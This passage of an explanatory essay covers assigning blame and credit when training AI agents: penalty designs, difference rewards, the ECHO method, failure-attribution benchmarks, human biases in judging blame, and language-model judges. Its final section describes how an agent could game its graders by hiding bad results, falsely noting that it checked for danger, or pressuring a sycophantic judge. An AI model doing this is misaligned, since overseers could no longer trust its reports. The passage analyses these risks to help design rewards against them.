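The camping example suggests a more general remedy, which is to keep the blame penalty and add a smaller penalty, μ, for any fire, whatever its cause. The agent then loses 100 + μ points for a fire it lights itself and μ points for any other fire.

In Herlau's original problem, where nobody can stop the arsonist, safe camping earns 10 − μ and unsafe camping earns 20 − 100 − μ, so the agent camps safely whatever the value of μ. If the agent can stop the arsonist for 1 point, or persuade another camper to light the fire, its best options are:

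| Choice | Total | Total if μ = 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Camp safely and stop the arsonist | 9 | 9 |
| Camp safely and ignore the arsonist | 10 − μ | −5 |
| Persuade another camper to light the fire | 19 − μ | 4 |

The agent protects the forest if μ is above 10. This spares the designer from having to decide how much of the other camper's act is the agent's doing.

But μ also gives the agent a reason to control people who have done nothing wrong. Suppose that ordinary visitors have a 10% chance of starting a fire by accident, and that the agent can close the forest to them for 5 points. Closing it saves 0.1 × μ points on average, so the agent will do so if μ is above 50. Any value between 10 and 50 works here. But if the agent could earn 80 points by working through the other camper, μ would have to be above 71 to deter it, which is high enough that the agent would close the forest.

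## Assigning credit and fault when training agents on long tasks

The camping agent makes one choice, so a penalty can only discourage that choice. Most agents take many steps before anyone can tell whether the task has succeeded. If a shopping agent takes forty steps and orders the wrong item, the training method has to discourage some of those steps and leave the others alone. Researchers call this problem *credit assignment*.

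The crudest way to assign credit is to treat every step of an attempt alike. In its basic form, GRPO makes all the steps of a below-average attempt less likely, including the good ones. Good steps appear more often in successful attempts than in failed ones, so these errors average out over many attempts, but learning is slow.

Credit assignment differs from blame because it only has to improve the policy. An undeserved penalty is unfair to a person, but in training it does damage only if it makes the policy worse. Suppose the manual for a database says that its prices are current, but they are six months old. An agent that looks up a price there has acted reasonably and is not to blame for the resulting mistake. Penalizing the lookup still helps if it leads the agent to use a better source.

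### The difference reward

The same problem arises when several agents share one reward. A classical solution, which David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer developed around 2000, is the *difference reward*. It is the team's result minus the result the team would have had if one agent's action had been different:

Dᵢ = G(a) − G(a with aᵢ replaced by cᵢ)

Here G is the team's result, a is the list of everyone's actions, and cᵢ is a default action for agent i, which is often to do nothing.

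For example, suppose three robots search a building. Searching room 1 earns the team 10 points, room 2 earns 6 and room 3 earns 4. A second robot in the same room adds nothing. Robots 1 and 2 both search room 1, and robot 3 searches room 2, so the team earns 16 points.

| Robot | Team's result if it had done nothing | Difference reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 0 |
| 2 | 16 | 0 |
| 3 | 10 | 6 |

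If robot 1 moves to room 3, the team earns 20 and robot 1's difference reward becomes 20 − 16 = 4. Its reward rises by as much as the team's, as it always does when the other agents' actions stay the same, because the subtracted term does not depend on robot 1's action. Robot 1's Shapley value would be 5 in room 1 and 4 in room 3, so using it as the reward would give robot 1 more for the worse choice.

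The baseline is a world in which one agent takes the default action and all the others do exactly what they did. This is the but-for test again, so robots 1 and 2 each get nothing for a search worth 10 points. That is wrong as an account of who found what, but it is useful for training because it shows that either robot could leave without lowering the score.

The choice of default also matters less here than for harm. If robot 1's default were to search room 3, it would get 16 − 20 = −4 for room 1 and 0 for room 3, and the gap would still be 4. With a harm penalty, the gap can change with the default because the penalty gives extra weight to losses relative to the default.

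Like marginal contribution, the method fails when two agents have to change together, for example if a room takes two robots to open.

A designer can apply the same idea to the steps of a single agent by replacing one step and rerunning the rest of the task. With forty steps and ten reruns per step to average out chance, this takes 400 partial runs for every failed attempt. Having a language model read the record and label the steps at fault takes less compute.

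### Original errors and inherited ones

Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *Of Errors and Echoes* to train agents that work with software tools. Their method, ECHO, is based on the observation that an error often shows up after the step that caused it. In their example, a customer asks for item A and wants to pay only by gift card.

| Step | What the agent does | Label | Adjustment to the reward |
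|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | selects item B, with the identifier K72 | new error | penalty |
| 2 | checks whether K72 is in stock | inherited consequence | none |
| 3 | keeps using K72 after seeing that it is the wrong item | missed correction | penalty |
| 4 | goes back to item A | successful correction | limited credit |
| 5 | pays by credit card | new error | separate penalty |

The judge is a language model that stays fixed during training. It first reads the whole record and proposes labels, then assesses up to eight steps separately, seeing only what the agent could see at the time. This restriction is close to the knowledge condition for blame. Step 2 gets no penalty because nothing had yet shown that K72 was wrong.

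ECHO then divides the penalties. Steps 1 and 3 both contributed to the wrong item, so each receives half of the penalty for it. An agent that repairs its own error can recover at most half of that error's penalty. If the error at step 1 had a penalty of 0.2, the repair at step 4 could earn a reward of at most 0.1. The agent therefore could not gain reward overall by making mistakes in order to fix them, the way the robot nanny did by pushing babies into the lake.

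This limit does not guarantee good behaviour. Diao and colleagues describe a case in which one internal parameter affects both how often the agent errs and how often it repairs its errors. If the repair rate is more than four times as sensitive to that parameter as the error rate, rewarding repairs makes errors more common, even though every error still loses the agent reward overall.

They trained two versions of the open-weight model Qwen3, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, on 92 tasks from the benchmark τ²-Bench that simulate customer service for shops and airlines. Training consisted of 75 updates, each using 12 tasks with eight attempts per task. The adjustments supplemented the usual reward for completing the task.

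Both versions scored higher than the other trained models of their size on five of six benchmarks. The 8-billion version scored 74.4% on ToolSandbox, which played no part in the training, while the best competitor scored 68.9%. But the competitors differed in more than their rewards. A fairer test is to keep the training the same and change only the reward:

| Reward for the 8-billion model | τ²-Bench | BFCL-v3 |
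|---|---|---|
| Final result only | 31.1% | 40.4% |
| Final result and the best simple penalty | 37.8% | 44.8% |
| ECHO | 40.6% | 49.2% |

Among the simple penalties, penalising only the first error worked best on τ²-Bench, and penalising every error worked best on BFCL-v3. These rules achieved about 70% of ECHO's gain on τ²-Bench and half of it on BFCL-v3. Much of the gain therefore comes from penalising particular steps at all.

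Diao and colleagues also removed parts of ECHO one at a time. Performance fell most when the judge no longer assessed each step using only what the agent knew at the time. So credit assignment seems to work better here when it doesn't fault reasonable steps, even though it may do so. This is probably because penalising step 2 would discourage the agent from checking stock, which is usually a good idea.

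### Either error or both

An appendix to the paper admits that one failed run cannot settle who or what was at fault. Let E₁ and E₂ be 1 if the agent made each of two errors, and let F be 1 if the task failed. If all three are 1, the record fits both

F = E₁ ∨ E₂

F = E₁ ∧ E₂

Correcting E₁ alone would have saved the task under the second equation, where both errors are needed to cause failure, but not under the first, where either is enough. Diao and colleagues therefore call their equal split a neutral convention rather than a measure of what each error caused.

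### Finding the decisive step

Several benchmarks test whether language models can find the step that caused a failure. The first, Who&When (2025), contains 184 failed runs by teams of language-model agents. Experts labelled the agent responsible and the *decisive* step, meaning the earliest step whose correction alone would have turned failure into success. This definition has trouble with the two equations above. If either of two errors was enough to cause the failure, correcting only one would not prevent it, so there is no decisive step. If both errors were needed, the earlier one gets all the fault.

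*Who&When Pro* gets its labels by experiment. It replays a successful run exactly up to some step and then inserts an error. According to *ReCast* (2026), it keeps the run only if the run then fails. This produced 12,326 failures whose decisive step is known.

Three papers from October and November 2026 give recent results. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, tested current commercial models. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Harnesses Evolve, Which Models Should Follow?*, trained a small model for the task. Luo, Ling and Fang (2026), in *CoLFA*, shortened the record by tracing how information passed between agents. These are the highest step accuracies in the three papers:

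| Benchmark | System | Right agent | Right step | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, teams built by an algorithm | GLM-5.3-Flash with CoLFA | 68.3% | 54.8% | Luo and colleagues |
| Who&When, teams built by hand | Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.6% | 39.3% | Zheng and colleagues |
| LongRCA | GLM-5.3-Flash with CoLFA | 52.3% | 23.6% | Luo and colleagues |
| TraceElephant | Qwen3.5-9B with reinforcement learning | 47.0% | 38.4% | Su and colleagues |
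| Who&When Pro | Qwen3.8-Max | 65.0% | 72.4% | Su and colleagues |

Finding the right step is harder in long records, and the runs in LongRCA average 156 steps, compared with about 9 for runs by the algorithm-built teams in Who&When. Newer or larger models do not reliably do better. With CoLFA, Claude Sonnet 5.5 found the right step in 46.2% of all Who&When runs, and the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash found it in 46.7%.

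How a benchmark gets its labels seems to matter more. Qwen3.8-Max found 72.4% of the decisive steps in Who&When Pro but only about 12% in either part of Who&When. The inserted errors in Who&When Pro may be easier to spot than the natural ones in Who&When, or the experts' labels in Who&When may often be debatable.

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence for the second explanation. Three experts independently marked every step that helped to cause a failure in 289 runs. Of the steps that anyone marked, only 16.2% were marked by all three experts, and 56.1% were marked by only one. The experts disagreed partly about what the agents should have done instead. One might expect them to search the web first, while another thinks that writing code first is fine. Most models did far better than chance when scored on how well they matched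 the experts' combined ranking of steps. The paper concludes that earlier benchmarks made models look worse than they are.

Zheng and colleagues suggest that models' internal activations contain more information about the failure than their answers do. They trained a simple classifier on the activations of small open models. For one 7-billion-parameter model, the classifier found the right step in 47.6% of the algorithm-built runs, while the model's own answers were right at most 14.3% of the time. However, the classifier learned from labelled examples and the prompted model did not, so some of the gap may come from the classifier learning how the experts tend to label.

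If a judge picks the wrong step half the time, many penalties will discourage behaviour that was not at fault. ECHO guards against this by having people check samples of each kind of label. If they cannot show with high confidence that the judge's error rate is below 10%, ECHO ignores that kind of label and uses only the final result.

### Running the counterfactual

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that researchers cannot tell a cause of failure from something that merely happened alongside it just by reading a record. They want researchers to restore the agent to the relevant moment, change only what the explanation says mattered, and let the agent continue. This test would distinguish the two equations above, since correcting E₁ saves the task under one but not the other. Researchers can often restore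 software to an earlier state, which doctors can't do with a patient.

Restoring a task's state exactly is harder than it looks. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated task in which tools sometimes failed at random, and restored each state five times with the same random seed. The five copies always matched one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved state left out the program's position in its sequence of random numbers. Once they restored that too, every copy matched the original.

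This test used a fixed script instead of a language model, and the differences never changed the final result, but they could still mislead someone who compares runs step by step. Several existing methods rerun agents from an intermediate point, but Pakhomov and Nijkamp found none that reports how closely the restored run matches the original. Exact replay may be impossible with models that run on a company's servers, in which case researchers have to compare averages over several reruns.

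*CARE* (2026) describes a training system for customer-service agents that, where it can, reruns failed tasks, varying the model, its instructions and its tools separately to find which one caused the failure. If it cannot isolate the cause, it labels the failure "multi-cause or unknown". One purpose is to avoid teaching the model to work around a broken tool. The best correction may therefore be to something other than the agent. In the example of the outdated database, this means fixing the database instead of discouraging the lookup.

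### Tracing behaviour to a stage of training

The fault may also lie in how developers trained the model. They usually train a model in stages, such as pretraining on a large body of text followed by fine-tuning on narrower data. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, ask how the model's behaviour would have differed if the updates from one stage had not occurred. If γ measures the behaviour and θ stands for the model's final parameters, the effect of a stage S is

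γ(θ) − γ(θ without S)

where "θ without S" means the parameters that result from skipping the updates in S and carrying out all the others.

Training a large model again without one stage would be very expensive, so Zhang and colleagues estimate the effect from the original training run:

1. Record how much each update in the stage changed the parameters.
2. Estimate how much of that change survived the later updates, using the curvature of the training loss.
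3. Multiply what survived by how sensitive the behaviour is to the parameters, and add up the results for all the updates in the stage.

Suppose a model has a single parameter and is trained in the simplest way. One update raises the parameter by 2, and each of the ten later updates removes a tenth of what remains of that change. The change remaining at the end of training is 2 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.70. If the behaviour score rises by 3 for each unit of the parameter, the estimated effect of the update is about 2.1. The initial change and the amount that remains do not depend on which behaviour is being studied, so developers can calculate them once and reuse the results.

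Zhang and colleagues report that the method identified training stages where models learned misleading shortcuts in image classification and toxic text detection. The estimate is approximate and least reliable when removing a stage would have changed the parameters a lot. Their derivation covers only one family of training algorithms, and developers often train large language models with others, such as Adam.

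As with any but-for test, if two stages each taught the model the same bad habit, neither would appear responsible. The baseline is also somewhat artificial because it keeps the later training data the same. A developer who had skipped a stage would probably have noticed the difference and changed what came next.

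## Blame as judged by people and by language models

Every formula for blame so far leaves choices to a modeller, such as which variables to include, which baseline to use or how much weight to give cost. A designer can avoid writing a formula by asking people to read records of what an agent did and grade how much blame the agent deserves. A reward model then learns to predict the grades, and its predictions become the agent's reward. A language model can also do the grading, much as ECHO's judge labels errors.

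Given enough examples, a reward model trained to minimise its squared error learns the average grade for each kind of record. If three people grade the same conduct 2, 4 and 6, it learns to predict 4. Averaging cancels out their disagreements but keeps any error they all share. What the agent learns therefore depends on what people respond to when they judge causes and blame.

### Broken rules

In *Causal judgment and moral judgment* (2008), Knobe and Fraser argued that people's moral judgments can affect their judgments about causes. In their best-known story, a receptionist keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants may take them, but professors are supposed to buy their own. An assistant and Professor Smith each take a pen, and later the receptionist needs to write down an important message but has no pens left.

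Each participant rated one statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). *Cause and Norm* (Hitchcock and Knobe, 2009) reports an average rating of 5.2 for "Professor Smith caused the problem" and 2.8 for the same statement about the assistant. Yet the problem would not have arisen if either had left the pens alone, so both pass the but-for test.

Hitchcock and Knobe tested whether people only meant that Smith was to blame. They gave 3,422 people stories in which something broke a norm but nobody was to blame for the result. In one, a pharmacist and a doctor both had to approve a drug, and the doctor did so against hospital policy. The patient recovered. In the other, a machine short-circuited because two wires touched the battery at once, but only the black wire was supposed to touch it.

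| Possible cause | Average agreement that it was the cause |
|---|---|
| The doctor, who broke the policy | 3.9 |
| The pharmacist, who followed the rules | 2.5 |
| The red wire, which was out of place | 4.9 |
| The black wire, which was in place | 2.7 |

The 327 participants who were philosophy professors or had doctorates in philosophy showed the same pattern.

### Whether the norm effect is a mistake

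Hitchcock and Knobe think that people are right to judge this way. A causal model already shows everything that could have prevented an outcome, but they argue that singling out some of those things as "the causes" helps us decide what to change. The receptionist could keep her pens by stopping either the professor or the assistant, but stopping the professor is better because he should not have been taking them. Correcting something unusual also tends to work in other cases. And putting a misplaced part back is less likely to disrupt the rest of a machine than moving a part that was in the right place.

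The psychologist Mark Alicke instead thinks the effect is a bias, in which people exaggerate how much a rule-breaker contributed because they want to blame that person. In his 1992 experiment, participants saw a speeding driver as more of a cause of a crash if he was hurrying home to hide cocaine than to hide an anniversary present. Justin Sytsma replied that people may assume the first man is a worse driver, which would be a relevant difference.

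In *Causation, Norms, and Cognitive Bias*, Güver and Kneer (2025) looked for rules that could not matter in this way. In their story, Mark smokes at a music festival while Lauren launches coloured powder over the crowd. Neither knows that the powder can burn. The powder touches Mark's cigarette, ignites and injures several people. In some versions Mark also breaks a rule: a ban on smoking, a ban on going topless, or a request that everyone wear a green cap to help set a world record.

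In the first experiment, each of 195 participants read one version. In the second, each of 287 read a version with a broken rule side by side with the version without one. The table gives the increase in how much of a cause Mark seemed to be, in standard deviations:

| Rule that Mark broke | Versions read separately | Versions read side by side |
|---|---|---|
| No smoking | 1.01 | 0.70 |
| No going topless | 0.63 | 0.09 |
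| Wear a green cap | 0.45 | −0.04 |

Participants who read only one version judged Mark to be more of a cause of the burns, and more to blame for them, when he was bareheaded. They did not think he knew about the danger or wanted anyone hurt. When people could compare the two versions, the effects of the dress code and the cap almost disappeared, which suggests that they were mistakes by the participants' own standards. The effect of the smoking ban shrank but remained large.

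Both sides therefore seem to be partly right, and a reward should copy only part of the effect. Penalties are meant to change behaviour, so if people tend to name as the cause whatever ought to change, their causal judgments are a reasonable guide to whom to penalise. Penalising the professor leaves the assistants free to take the pens they need. But a reward model trained on records graded one at a time would also penalise agents more heavily for accidents that happened while they were breaking an irrelevant rule. Showing graders pairs of records that differ only in the broken rule should remove much of this error.

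Comparison does not help when graders disagree about the rules. Hitchcock and Knobe cite an experiment in which people who opposed abortion and people who supported abortion rights made different causal judgments about acts meant to end a pregnancy. Training on each group's grades would produce a different reward. In a team, an agent's grade may also depend on what its teammates did. *An interaction effect of norm violations on causal judgment* (2022) found, in studies of 1,000 and 3,000 people, that how much people think one thing caused an outcome depends partly on whether something else broke a norm.

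### Contributions to a group's result

When several people contribute to a result, their shares of the blame partly follow Chockler and Halpern's measure, 1/(k + 1), where k is the number of other contributions that would have had to change before a given person's mattered. *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals* (Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan, 2013) reviews experiments on this. In one, teams of four estimated how many triangles a complicated figure contained, and in one version a team won only if every player came within 2 of the right number. When several players missed, each got less blame if more teammates would have had to do better before that player's answer mattered, as the measure predicts. But a player who was off by 4 got more blame than one who was off by 3, although both had failed and the difference did not affect the result.

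In another experiment, a team won if players C and D both succeeded at a clicking task and at least one of A and B did too. If all four fail, the measure gives each player 1/3, because two others would have to succeed before that player's result mattered. But participants blamed C and D more than A and B.

Lagnado and colleagues explain this by adding *criticality*, which is how important a player seems before anyone has acted. In a simple version, C and D each have a criticality of 1 because the team cannot win without them, while A and B each have ½ because either can replace the other. A new experiment varied both criticality and how close each player came to being decisive, and its results supported an account that combines the two.

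Criticality also explains a judgment about bystanders that the measure fails to predict. If five people watch an attack without intervening, and any one of them could have stopped it, each has a degree of responsibility of 1, the same as someone who watches alone. But people tend to hold the lone bystander more responsible.

A reward learned from such judgments would penalise each agent less for failing to help when many others could have helped, so each agent's incentive to help would shrink as the number of potential helpers grew. An agent could also still reduce its share of the blame by recruiting others, unless the graders could see who did the recruiting.

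### Good decisions with bad results

People also judge a decision by how it turned out, even when they know everything the decision-maker knew. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man had a heart condition that kept him from working. Bypass surgery would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from the operation. His physician decided to operate. The average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died.

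Twenty students is a very small sample, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart surgery case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one outcome. They rated the physician's decision 1.81 on average after a success and 0.45 after a failure. The effect also appeared among the 44 people who said outcomes should not count. Their ratings of decisions by physicians and patients averaged 1.71 after a success and 0.96 after a failure.

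Baron and Hershey point out that using the outcome to judge a decision can be sensible when the decision-maker knew things the judge does not. A death is then some evidence that the risk was higher than it looked. A grader reading the record of an agent's work is often in this position. Outcome bias is the extra weight people give to the result when it gives no further information about the decision.

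In training, this bias does less harm than in a court, because an agent makes the same kind of decision many times. If graders give 1.81 to each success and 0.45 to each failure, a decision that succeeds with probability p has an average grade of

0.45 + 1.36p

This is an ordinary reward for good results plus a constant. At the stated 92% chance of success, the average reward is 1.70. If the true chance is 70%, the average falls to 1.40, so the bias partly corrects the graders' mistake about the chance of success. But an agent that can make a failure look like a success gains 1.36 points each time it does so.

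### Blame and wrongness

How much an outcome affects graders' judgments depends on the question they are asked. *Crime and punishment* (Cushman, 2008) begins with two drunk drivers in Massachusetts. One hits a tree and can expect a $250 fine, while the other kills a girl and faces two and a half to fifteen years in prison.

In Cushman's experiments, a typical story is about Jenny, who is welding metal that her partner is holding. The story varies whether she believes the heat will burn her partner's hand, whether she wants it to, and whether it does. Cushman used eight such settings with eight versions of each, and put each question to 160 people. The table shows how much of the variation in their answers each factor explained:

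| Question | Jenny's belief | Jenny's desire | The outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| How wrong was her behaviour? | 62% | 21% | 3% |
| Was it permissible or forbidden? | 63% | 21% | 3% |
| How much blame does she deserve? | 50% | 13% | 22% |
| How much should she be punished? | 38% | 30% | 20% |

The outcome explained about seven times as much of the variation in answers about blame as in answers about wrongness. A designer who wants an agent judged by what it had reason to expect should therefore ask graders how wrong the conduct was rather than how much blame it deserves.

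In another of Cushman's experiments, Jenny tries to burn her partner, who happens to let go in time. In one version the partner is unhurt. In the other, the partner then picks up a different piece of hot metal and is burned anyway. People blamed Jenny *less* in the second version, although she acted the same way and her partner was worse off. Cushman suggests that people assign blame through two competing mental processes. In one, they start from the harm and look for whoever caused it. In the other, they start from the act and consider what the person believed and wanted. On this account, when something else caused the harm, the first process leads people to clear Jenny. When there is no harm, that process doesn't apply, and people judge her mainly by her bad intention.

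Under a reward that copied this pattern, an agent that had tried and failed to burn down the forest would receive a smaller penalty if an arsonist then burned it down than if the forest survived. The agent would therefore have no reason to stop the arsonist and some reason to help him secretly.

### Language models as graders

People cannot read every record in a large training run, so designers increasingly use language models to do the grading. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, from October 2026, tested 32 models on 7,639 questions about responsibility and blame. Some stories came from psychology, and others from Reddit posts in which people asked whether they had behaved badly. In one story, a general orders a strike on either of two abandoned buildings, unaware that workers are cleaning one of them. The platoon leader and the soldier both know, but the platoon leader picks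 that building, and the strike injures the workers. The model has to rate each man's responsibility, and separately his blame, as high, medium, low or none.

Two psychologists answered the same questions, and the benchmark includes only those on which they agreed. The best model, Grok-4.3, matched their answers 58% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Most models were better at giving the exact level of responsibility than the exact level of blame, but they were better at ranking the people in a story by blame than by responsibility. Larger open models agreed with the psychologists more often. The scores may overstate the models' ability, because dropping the disputed questions probably removed many of the hardest.

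The researchers also trained simple classifiers to read five factors from the internal activations of five small models, each with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They then pushed the activations towards or away from each factor to see whether the model's judgment became harsher or milder.

| Factor | Effect on the model's judgment |
|---|---|
| Intention (the person acted deliberately) | as expected in all five models |
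| Duty to prevent the harm | as expected in all five models |
| Voluntariness | as expected in all five models, but only at some layers |
| Foreknowledge | varied between models, and between responsibility and blame |
| Practical control over the outcome | rarely as expected |

Knowledge and control, two of the three conditions that most accounts of moral responsibility share, were among the factors with the least consistent effects. A judge that works like this might penalise an agent for a deliberate act that breached a duty without properly checking whether the agent could have foreseen or prevented the harm. Larger models may do better, but the researchers did not look inside any of them.

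An earlier project, MoCa (2023), took its stories from published experiments on causal and moral judgment. It found that newer models agreed with people more often overall, but weighed the factors behind the judgments differently from people.

Models also make mistakes about causation itself. *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* (2025) gave models 1,000 medical scenarios without enough information to show that a treatment worked, and every model tested still tended to infer that it did. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) reports the opposite fault in models trained for safety, which often rejected real causal links. The survey *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models* (2026) describes both faults. It reports that early GPT models inferred causes where there were none, while Qwen models often answered that there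 was too little information when the text contained enough. Current models do well on short yes-or-no questions but worse when an event in a long text has several causes of different strengths, as is often the case in records of agents' failures.

The choice of judge can therefore change the reward a great deal. A judge that treats too many steps as causes penalises harmless ones and makes the agent overly cautious, while one that rarely finds the evidence sufficient leaves real faults unpenalised.

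### Earning a better grade

An agent trained on grades learns to do whatever raises them, and the experiments suggest two ways it could raise them without behaving better. If graders assess blame, the outcome matters a good deal, so the agent can get a better grade by hiding a bad result. If they assess wrongness, the outcome hardly matters and the agent's beliefs matter most, so it can get a better grade by appearing to have expected no harm. For example, it could write in its notes that it had checked for danger when it had not.

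A language model used as a judge may also give in to pressure. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* found that models tend to agree with users who push them towards an answer. If the record contains the agent's own account of events, the agent can use it to push the judge in the same way. The paper proposes checking whether the judge's reasoning supports its verdict. This can catch a judge that gives in without a reason, but not one that reasons correctly from a false record.

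Designers can make this harder by giving the judge logs that the agent cannot edit and having the judge grade the decision before it sees the result. Hiding the result removes outcome bias, but it also hides evidence that a risk was higher than the agent said. To avoid the bias and still use that evidence, a designer could grade the decision without the result and add a separate penalty for the measured harm.

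Even an honest and complete record does not show what would have happened otherwise. A grader who reads it cannot tell whether a patient who died after taking a drug would have lived without it. An ordinary reward has the same limitation.
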